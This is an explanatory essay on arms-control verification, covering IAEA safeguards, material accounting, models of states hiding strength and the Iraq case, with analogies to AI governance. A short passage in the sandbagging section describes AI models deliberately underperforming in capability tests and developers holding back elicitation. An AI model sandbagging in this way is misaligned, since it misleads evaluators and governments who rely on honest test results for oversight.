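# Sandbagging and undisclosed capabilities as obstacles to arms control: the nuclear record and AI

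## Declarations, verification and the ways to misreport

In arms control, states agree to limit weapons, or the materials and activities that lead to them, and to let others check whether they comply. A government knows what it has built, while its partners know only what it tells them and what they can find out. Governments have used that advantage to hide whole weapons programmes and to report smaller stocks than they had, and at least one that had disarmed failed to convince others of it. Most of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons, where international inspection goes back more than fifty years. Researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI). A government or a company might hold a more capable AI system than it admits, and an AI model might itself do worse in a test than it could. Deliberately performing or reporting below one's real capability is usually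 called sandbagging.

### The parts of an agreement

Most agreements have a limit, a declaration, some means of verification and a response to violations.

The limit sets what the parties may not have or do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts nuclear treaties into three types. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. In other treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed to cap, and then reduce, the numbers or types of nuclear weapons they had ready to launch. Under test-ban treaties, the parties gave up some or all nuclear test explosions.

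A declaration is a party's own statement, under an agreement, of what it has and where it is. NPT states without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, which they may lawfully hold for energy. Several US–Soviet agreements did not require declarations, and each side counted the other's weapons with national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, used without the other side's cooperation. Under later agreements, the two governments also told each other the number, type and location of every weapon the treaty covered, and sent inspectors to check. Declarations are useful because an inspector can show them to be wrong. If a government lists forty missiles at a base and an inspector finds forty-one, there is little room to dispute that the declaration was wrong, whereas without the list the extra missile would only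 change an estimate.

Verification is how other parties, or an agency, judge whether declarations and conduct match the agreement. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, call it the backbone of any arms-control regime, and add that some treaties have more inspection mechanisms than others and some give inspectors deeper access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, says in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) that it aims for credible assurance but that absolute assurance is impossible. It also expects the risk of early detection to deter some states from attempting violations.

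The IAEA can report a state's non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, as it did with Iraq in 1991 (US Department of Energy timeline, 2021), but this does not by itself give inspectors the access they lacked. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. A year later, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that Iran still kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites and that 440 kg of high-enriched uranium remained unaccounted for (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026). These four governments are Iran's opponents in the dispute, but they cited the reports of the IAEA's own Director General on the missing access. They also acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections.

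A response also has to come in time. Breakout means moving from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability before others can respond, and a state that already has nuclear material could do this quickly. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would need one to three weeks if it started from pure chemical compounds, and one to three months if it started from irradiated reactor fuel.

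### Two kinds of nuclear verification

People who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI often treat nuclear verification as a single practice. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that they move freely between two practices with different purposes.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections inside a state by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons. Inspectors check whether a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, and they try to detect in time any diversion of enough material for a weapon. A state is non-compliant if it refuses safeguards or violates them. Most of the material is ordinary reactor fuel and its ingredients, which the state has a right to own.

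The other practice is between rival states that have agreed on a limit. It has no general form. The parties negotiate a protocol, ideally as part of a binding treaty, and each then judges whether the other's observed conduct fits what they agreed. The weapons are often legal up to some number, and a violation might be deploying a type that the treaty bans. Some of these arrangements are very intrusive. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what came out of a plant in Utah. Other arrangements work entirely at a distance. Some 300 sensor stations around the world monitor for nuclear tests by picking up the waves and airborne particles that explosions produce.

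According to Panda, writers on AI usually apply the IAEA model to compute, meaning the computing work used to train or run an AI model, or the chips that do it. The IAEA model suits checking, for example, whether the data centres in one country are doing what their owners report. It is less suited to a limit on the most capable systems of two rival powers, each of which would regard those systems as part of its own strength. An AI agreement could well need both practices, since it would have to bind governments as well as the companies on their territory. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, although the available technology also limited it.

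### Correctness and completeness

A declaration may contain something untrue or leave something out. The IAEA calls a declaration correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it had to.

For its first decades the agency concentrated on correctness. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform of the system in the 1990s, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors used to verify a state's initial report and then check the locations it listed one by one, on the unspoken assumption that the report was complete. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in the early 1990s, the agency could no longer rely on that assumption. In 1991 the Board told the agency to verify that South Africa's first report was complete, and in 1995 it reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should cover completeness as well as correctness. Lawyers and some governments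 have disputed the agency's authority to look for undeclared material, but since the early 1990s the agency has come to operate on the view that it has that authority.

Completeness is the harder of the two to establish because inspectors have to search for whatever the state has not declared. To check what it has declared, they visit each place on the state's list, weigh and measure what is there, and compare the results with the state's records. They have no such list for undeclared items, which could be anywhere in the country, and finding one building empty does not help them judge what is in the next.

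So inspectors judge a state's declaration by whether it is consistent with other evidence. According to Hooper's article for the IAEA, they check whether imports, production and stocks of nuclear material fit the programme the state describes, whether dust and other environmental samples match the declared activities, whether closed plants are in the condition the state reported, and whether research plans make sense for the reactors it says it wants. The agency also uses satellite images, technical journals and information from third parties, including, as Baker notes, tips from national intelligence services. The Additional Protocol, an agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and access by requiring a state to report on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste and to open all buildings on a nuclear site at short notice.

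Even with those powers, the agency needs help from the state it is checking. Reconstructing the history of a nuclear programme may require old operating records, interviews and visits that the state has no legal duty to provide. Hooper contrasts South Africa, which cooperated through a long and difficult review, with North Korea, which cooperated at first but then less and less as problems came to light.

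In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The stronger conclusion means only that the agency evaluated all the information available to it and found no indication of anything undeclared.

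Baker's review of the record supports the same conclusion. The system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though each of the weapons programmes behind them either ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon. The strongest system, with the Additional Protocol, had no known major failure up to 2023, but an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record.

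### How inspectors count nuclear material

Checking correctness is a kind of bookkeeping. The operator of a plant takes stock, records everything that enters and leaves, and takes stock again. The opening stock plus the additions minus the removals gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The difference between that and the amount the operator actually measures is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

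MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant opens with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. The book inventory is 105 kg. If the operator measures 104.6 kg, the MUF is 0.4 kg.

For countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. The IAEA expects some MUF at plants that handle powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks in pipes and vessels. Its standard for a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel is a relative uncertainty of 1 per cent (one standard deviation), which comes to 8 kg if the plant handles 800 kg between stocktakings. If the errors are normally distributed and inspectors accept one false alarm in twenty balances, a loss would have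 to reach about 3.3 standard deviations, or 26 kg, for them to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it from the books alone. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and at large plants they can draw up balances far more often than once a year.

The agency judges whether such gaps matter using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in high-enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235). The significant quantity allows for losses during processing and is not the same as a critical mass.

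*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the agency uses the significant quantity to plan inspections, so that nobody can divert such an amount between two visits. Readers often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes other assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg of plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already short, and the choice of number has become a political matter among its members. Other critics want a much deeper cut. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to divide the figures for plutonium and high-enriched uranium by about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to roughly 1 kg. If these critics are right, a state could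 divert enough for a weapon while the agency met its own inspection goals.

### Five things a party may do

A party that does not want others to know exactly what it has can choose among several courses.

- It can hide a programme. Iraq worked secretly towards nuclear weapons while it was a member of the NPT and under safeguards.
- It can understate a quantity. IAEA inspectors concluded from their own measurements that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared in 1992.
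- It can stay silent where no rule requires disclosure. South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991.
- It can leave others guessing. Israel, which never joined the NPT, has for decades neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons.
- It can overstate. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a Soviet force of long-range missiles much larger than the one he had.

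A party that hides a programme or understates a quantity commits a violation if an agreement requires it to report that programme or quantity. An undeclared capability is a facility, stock, weapon or system that a party had to report and did not. The term "undisclosed capability" is wider and covers any capability that its owner keeps secret, whether or not a rule required a report. South Africa's bombs were undisclosed in the 1980s, but the country had not yet accepted any duty under the NPT to declare them.

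Not reporting a new nuclear facility can become a violation when the rules change. Under the older IAEA arrangements, a state had to give the agency preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered the facility, so it could lawfully spend years building a plant without telling the agency. In 1992 the IAEA Board approved a stricter text, under which a state that has accepted it must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

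A party with no obligation to disclose its capabilities breaks no agreement by leaving others to guess about them. But once a state has promised inspectors a full account, giving an incomplete one can put it in breach, even if it has nothing left to hide. Iraq came close to this situation in the years before the 2003 invasion.

Boasting is also lawful, but a false entry in a declaration is a violation whether the figure is too high or too low. Inflated figures can hide material. The IAEA's glossary lists overstating what has left the inventory, such as shipments and waste, as a concealment method, along with understating what has come in. An operator who discards 4 kg of plutonium but records 12 kg has 8 kg, one significant quantity, that no longer appears in the books.

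### Sandbagging by states, developers and AI models

The term sandbagging comes from gambling and sport, where players hide their strength to draw bigger bets or get an easier handicap. In arms control, a state sandbags when it deliberately declares or shows less than it has, perhaps because an honest account would help an enemy.

With AI, the same thing could happen at two further levels, the developer and the model. The developer, the company or laboratory that builds the model, might report a poor test result while knowing that the model can do better. It might also cause a poor result by holding back on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. For instance, it could test a model's skill at breaking into computers without the software tools it normally uses. The model itself might also give wrong answers on purpose, a behaviour that researchers have produced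 in experiments.

It matters whether the model, the developer or the government misreports a capability. If the model lowers its own score, the developer and the government may both report that score in good faith, and the declaration is false although no person has lied. Nuclear inspectors have found forged records and dummy fuel elements, but they have never faced this problem, because the weight of plutonium does not depend on whether someone is measuring it.

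Sandbagging requires intent, and so do the kinds of misreporting in the five examples. If a clerk enters the wrong weight by mistake, or a better instrument yields a better figure, under IAEA rules the operator files a correction that identifies the earlier entry. A MUF of a few kilograms may only reflect the limits of a plant's scales. Likewise, an evaluator who has not found the right way to prompt a model will record a low score, even though neither the model nor its developer is holding anything back. An honest omission can still have legal consequences, because the IAEA defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its safeguards obligations, without mentioning motive.

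A measurement error and a false declaration can produce the same discrepancy. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is sometimes negative, an apparent gain. Losses that accumulate over several balances therefore look more suspicious than a single loss, and the agency can add balances together to look for them. But a badly calibrated instrument also errs in the same direction every time, so the pattern alone does not prove intent. Inspectors learn more by raising the discrepancy with the state and seeing whether it produces the records, lets inspectors into the building and corrects the entry.

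## Why a state hides strength, and why that blocks agreement

A government that declares less than it has risks being caught by inspectors, so it must expect to gain something by it. Political scientists have looked for that gain in the way rival states bargain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since war is destructive and risky and there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. Each can then expect 40 from war (half of 100, minus the losses), so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40.

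Fearon found two reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. One is that they have private information about their capabilities and willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it. If one state in the example could persuade its rival that it would win seven wars in ten, it could hold out for at least 60. The rival knows this, so it discounts the claim even when it is true. The other is that a state may be unable to commit credibly to keeping a bargain, for instance because it expects to be stronger next year and could then demand more.

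In this example the incentive is to look strong, as Khrushchev tried to do when he boasted about Soviet missiles. Explaining why a strong state would want to look weak requires a further step.

### Looking weak on purpose

In the autumn of 1950 the United States had to decide whether to extend the Korean War into North Korea. China had warned against it but seemed to have made few preparations to fight. In late November American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into the country. They marched by mountain roads, hid their animals and equipment by day, and had orders to stand still if an aircraft flew over. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war, and a mass Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

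China might have kept the Americans away from its border by showing them this army, which could not deter anyone while it was hidden. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) argues that the secrecy made sense because the Americans, had they known about the army, might have destroyed it from the air before it reached the battlefield and might have put more effort into the war. China therefore had to choose between improving its chance of preventing a war and improving its chance of doing well in one.

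Slantchev built a model of this choice in which the order of moves matters. A state that knows whether it is strong or weak demands a share of a disputed prize. Its opponent, which does not know this, accepts or refuses. If the opponent refuses, war follows, but the opponent can first decide, based on the demand, whether to pay for extra forces. In earlier models, the two sides fixed their forces before either chose to attack, so a state gained no battlefield advantage by appearing weaker than it was.

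Slantchev assumes that extra forces are worth their cost only against a strong enemy. The opponent therefore prepares only if it thinks the probability that it faces a strong state is above a threshold:

q = (k − b_w) / (b_s − b_w)

Here k is the cost of preparing, b_w is the amount by which preparation lowers the other state's chance of victory if that state is weak, and b_s is the amount if it is strong.

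Suppose, as an invented example, that a weak state would beat an unprepared opponent with probability 0.30 and a prepared one with probability 0.25, while a strong state would do so with probabilities 0.70 and 0.40, respectively. Preparing costs the opponent a tenth of the prize, and war costs each side a twentieth. The opponent then prepares if it thinks the probability that the state is strong is above (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.30 − 0.05), or 0.2.

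With these numbers, the model has an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side can gain by changing alone) in which a weak state demands 43 per cent of the prize and the opponent agrees. A strong state can demand 55 per cent, but then faces a 60 per cent risk of war against a prepared opponent. A weak state would not run that risk, so the larger demand convinces the opponent that the state is strong. On average, a strong state does equally well by demanding 43 per cent and passing for weak. If the opponent initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the state is strong, a strong state will pass for weak three times in eight. If it did so more often, the opponent would start to prepare on hearing the smaller demand.

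The opponent accepts the modest demand in this example, so the feint leads to no surprise attack. Slantchev finds a more dangerous case, in which the terms available to a weak state are so poor that a strong one would rather fight even a prepared enemy. The strong state will then ask for those terms only if there is some chance that the opponent refuses and goes to war unprepared. Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable. If the strong state's chance of winning against an unprepared opponent rises from 0.70 to 0.80, it feigns weakness only one time in four, because an opponent with more to lose from being unprepared needs less suspicion to take precautions.

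Slantchev calls this behaviour sandbagging and applies the same reasoning to secret defensive alliances. Such an alliance cannot deter an attacker who does not know about it, but it does deny the attacker the chance to prepare. He uses the Korean episode to motivate the model and describes his own sketch of it as cursory, so it is weak evidence that Chinese leaders reasoned this way. China had also sent warnings through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, and poor communication may explain some of the failure. Still, the model shows that a rival cannot safely assume a state is weak because it has not shown strength. The same caution applies to a low declaration from a state that thinks it may have to fight.

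### When a secret is worth giving up

Most weapons still work after the enemy learns of them, but some capabilities depend so heavily on secrecy that revealing them may destroy them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American submarine tracking. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at following Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of this ability.

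A government can gain politically by revealing such a capability, which may deter enemies and reassure allies. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, described the policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it can duplicate it, and so has a fallback, and if there is doubt about whether the adversary can respond with countermeasures.

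Their earlier essay contrasts a capability that the United States hid with one that it revealed. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses that the programme exploited fairly easily, and the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing procedures and encryption would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet side. The CANOPY WING story rests on allegations, and neither case proves which consideration decided whether the United States hid or revealed the capability.

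Sometimes a state can show what a weapon does and hide how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that the technology was effective while feeding it false technical details. In *Article Review 145*, a review of the later article, US Naval War College professor Holmes (2020) argues more generally that the choice between hiding and revealing is seldom all or nothing. Holmes adds that secrecy also has a military drawback, because forces that cannot practise openly with a weapon may use it badly.

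A state that volunteers information about its capabilities chooses when to release it, who sees it and how much detail to give. An arms-control declaration removes that choice, because the state has to report whatever the agreement covers, including capabilities that disclosure would ruin. If a capability is irreplaceable and easy to counter, its owner has a strong reason to keep it out of the agreement or leave it out of the declaration.

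### Why inspection can be dangerous

Fearon's puzzle applies to weapons as well as wars. Rivals who arm against each other pay heavily for a balance of power they could in principle have agreed on for nothing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016 and asks why states do not save more of this money by agreement.

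Coe and Vaynman think the fear that the other side will cheat cannot fully explain why states fail to reach arms control agreements, because others can observe a state's arming, unlike its resolve. A state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. A full explanation must therefore also account for why states so often refuse to give that access.

Their model has two states, A and B, and A wants to prevent B from arming. In each period A either takes costly action against B, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers to settle the issues in dispute. B then chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in arms, which is costly and may not succeed. At the start of the next period A may receive evidence of the investment, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring.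 In the simplest version, A never receives a false alarm.

Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, since a better-armed B can insist on better terms. A either puts up with this or responds with war or arms of its own. With an agreement, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with more generous terms for as long as A detects no cheating. B has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

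The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, W is what B could get once newly armed, V is what it gets as punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts whatever happens next period. On the left, S is the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. B loses this reward if the arming succeeds, because new strength becomes visible at once. If the arming has not yet succeeded, B loses the reward only if monitoring detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. A stronger temptation requires a higher τ. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

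Monitoring can also show A things that would help it in a war or an arms race, such as the weak points of a base or the condition of other weapons. If A learns enough, it will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. B foresees this and refuses to allow that much monitoring. The security requirement therefore sets a maximum level of monitoring, the highest at which A would still rather keep the agreement. If the minimum that reassures A is above the maximum that is safe for B, no agreement that depends on inspection is possible. This tension is called the transparency–security trade-off. It combines Fearon's two reasons, since B's arming stays hidden from A only because A cannot commit to not exploiting what inspectors would see.

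In the model, an agreement is always possible when inspection reveals nothing useful except whether B is arming, however tempting it is to cheat. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had started and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. Signing therefore leaves A no worse off militarily, and if B complies, both sides save the cost of arming. Fear of cheating prevents a deal only when the inspection that would remove the fear is dangerous to the inspected state.

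This conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. Coe and Vaynman treat inspection as nearly free, which is reasonable if the alternative is an arms race, and they assume that some level of access would reveal any violation. They also assume that a state that succeeds in arming announces it to bargain from strength. Slantchev's argument is a reason to doubt this last assumption, since a state that expects to fight may keep its new weapons secret. Only monitoring would then expose the violation, so an agreement would probably need more of it.

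### A simplified example

A cruder calculation than Coe and Vaynman's shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose that a state gains G if it cheats without detection and loses L if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. This is zero or less, so that cheating does not pay, when

d ≥ G / (G + L)

Under a modest agreement, where cheating would bring a small advantage (G = 3, L = 5), inspectors need at least a 0.375 chance of catching a violation. Under an agreement that bans a decisive weapon, where G = 20 and L is still 5, they need at least a 0.8 chance. If the inspected state can tolerate only enough inspection to give a 0.6 chance of detection, only the modest agreement is possible.

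| | G | L | Detection needed | Detection tolerated | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest limit | 3 | 5 | 0.375 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Ban on a decisive weapon | 20 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |

Negotiators could save the ban by raising the penalty from 5 to about 13.4, reducing the gain from cheating to 7.5, or designing inspections that reach a 0.8 chance of detection without revealing more than the inspected state can accept. If inspections revealed nothing except whether the state was cheating, it could accept any level of inspection. A detection chance of about 0.995 would then be enough to deter cheating even if the gain were 1,000. This matches Coe and Vaynman's result that an agreement is always available when there is no trade-off.

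### What decides whether inspection is tolerable

How much inspection an agreement needs depends largely on the weapon it limits. A weapon that is small and that a state can build quickly at many sites, or one that resembles civilian equipment, needs closer checks. How much inspection a state can tolerate depends on what other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants and is hard to disguise. Weapons work is small in scale, can pass for tests of conventional explosives, and could take place on many military bases. Inspectors would need to enter those bases, where they would see much that is unrelated to the ban.

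In a country with a free press and privately owned factories, inspectors learn little that is not already public. A government that hides the condition of its army and economy has more to lose from inspection. But Slantchev argues that openness may hurt democracies in a crisis, because they cannot easily conceal their resolve. American officials in the Cold War also believed that openness put their country at a disadvantage, and they pressed for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted.

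Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the arms talks between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991, where inspectors needed access to places that also held the secrets of Saddam Hussein's personal security. Their clearest comparison is between two rounds of negotiation over intermediate-range missiles, because both rounds involved the same weapons and the same rival governments. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to realise they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

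In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed closely inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor to show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Both sides accepted that the arrangement could miss some violations, leading to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles.

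The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since governments also had other motives for arming. But officials on both sides did discuss the problem from the start. In a 1951 report, the CIA noted that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more likely. It recommended limiting inspection, even though only thorough inspection could confirm Soviet compliance.

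Coe and Vaynman suggest two ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying, provided both sides trust it and no intelligence service penetrates it. Better satellites and sensors could let each side watch the other from outside, with less access or none. States checked the interwar limits on battleships from outside, since ordinary spying was enough.

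### Two properties of a technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is dual-use tells us little about whether states can limit it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) replaces this broad label with two properties. One is distinguishability, which is how easily observers can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two uses follow the same path of development, how and where their owners deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more inspection.

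Integration is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many applications tend to spread furthest. States can tolerate less inspection of highly integrated technologies, because inspectors who come to look at one item will also see others that share its components or stand beside it. The inspectors may also learn commercial secrets or how much a country's factories could produce in wartime.

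| | Little integrated | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects; long-range missiles since about 1970 | Modest prospects; warships and aircraft, with intelligence or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects; nuclear technology, with intrusive inspection of a narrow field | Worst prospects; cyber weapons, drones and, since about 1970, space technology |

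To test these expectations, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so they counted 29 cases. Sixteen were easy to distinguish but widely integrated, and six were hard to distinguish but not widely integrated. Only two had the most favourable combination, being easy to distinguish and not widely integrated. The other five were hard to distinguish and widely integrated, the worst combination, which they call the "dead zone". They found just one agreement in that group, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

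The researchers themselves rated each technology as high or low on each property, and only five cases fell in the worst category. In several other cases, including torpedoes and hypersonic vehicles, they could not separate the effect of the technology from other influences. But they also left out components such as semiconductors, which no agreement limits and most of which they would have placed in the worst category. Including them would have made the theory look more successful, although states had little interest in limiting them in the first place.

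Nuclear technology shows why the two properties need separate treatment. Its civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and the two programmes follow much the same path until the final stage. American officials understood this by the 1950s, and in 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be nearest to having a bomb. A satellite image of a nuclear plant therefore does not establish its purpose, so the NPT needed inspectors inside the buildings.

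States could accept those inspectors because nuclear technology is largely separate from a country's other activities. It is expensive, has few uses besides strategic weapons and electricity, and is usually isolated for safety and security. An inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. During the NPT negotiations in 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention a danger to the rest of their defences. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb and give it less reason to attack.

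### The talks on anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved from the best category to the worst, and the outcome of negotiations changed with it. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what Soviet ones were for. A 1966 US report concluded that a programme to put bombs in orbit would be extremely hard to hide. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such bombs without providing for inspections, because the United States trusted its own ability to observe.

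In the 1970s, after the Apollo missions, crewed spaceflight turned to space stations and the planned American Space Shuttle. These were civilian craft, but they could carry out many kinds of rendezvous in orbit, and a craft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Soviet officials feared that the Shuttle might attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Militaries also began to use satellites in ordinary operations for navigation and targeting, while companies began to rely on them for shipping and surveying.

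The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 without reaching agreement. In the first talks, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspection might have helped, but the administration judged that the information inspectors would learn could create an unacceptable risk.

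A government that does not want a ban has an incentive to call it unverifiable, and this administration was pursuing missile defence. US-Soviet relations had also worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but poor relations alone do not easily explain why the two governments could agree about missiles and not about satellites. The first satellite talks stalled before the invasion, in the same year that the two governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles. The last talks failed while they were accepting elaborate inspections of missiles.

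The two theories differ on what made it possible to limit missiles themselves. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but in the 1970s they limited long-range missiles without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles. Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Both changes happened over roughly the same years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

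### Political change as an opening

Rivals sometimes reach an arms-control agreement after years of refusing one, even though the technology's properties change slowly. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman looks for the reason in domestic politics. She counts about 225 agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states in that period. She argues that agreements become more likely when a new leader, a cabinet change or public unrest makes a state's rivals less sure of its intentions. Most scholars have treated such uncertainty as a danger.

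In her account, uncertainty can lead both friendly and hostile states to make formal agreements. States that already trust each other may restrain themselves without one. When upheaval in one of them weakens that trust, the others hedge by putting the arrangement in writing and adding light measures such as an exchange of reports. Enemies start out confident that the other side would cheat. If a political change makes them less sure, they may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

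Another invented example shows why enemies would need both the doubt about whether the other side would cheat and the monitoring. Suppose a state gains 6 from an agreement if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without close monitoring and 4 with it. If the state thinks its rival is 90 per cent likely to cheat, even a closely monitored agreement has an expected value of −3. If a change of leadership lowers that estimate to 50 per cent, the agreement is worth +1 with close monitoring and −2 without it.

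Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. In Moscow, memos from late 1986 had covered how Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses might affect American policy. Vaynman concedes that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, so the claim that doubt about Washington helped bring Moscow to an agreement is partly an inference.

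Her explanation is compatible with the one she and Coe gave for the same treaty. Political change may have persuaded each government that an agreement was worth trying, but it did not make Soviet or American factories safer to inspect. The two sides were still arguing about inspections in the last stages of the talks, after they had settled which missiles to eliminate.

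## Iraq: a hidden programme, then a disarmament nobody believed

In the 1980s Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors. By the late 1990s it no longer had one but could not convince its opponents that it had stopped. In 2003 the United States led an invasion largely to end weapons programmes that no longer existed.

### What inspectors could see before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and placed its declared nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, just south of Baghdad, twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these facilities covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi scientists did most of their secret development work in undeclared buildings on the site that inspectors had no authority to enter.

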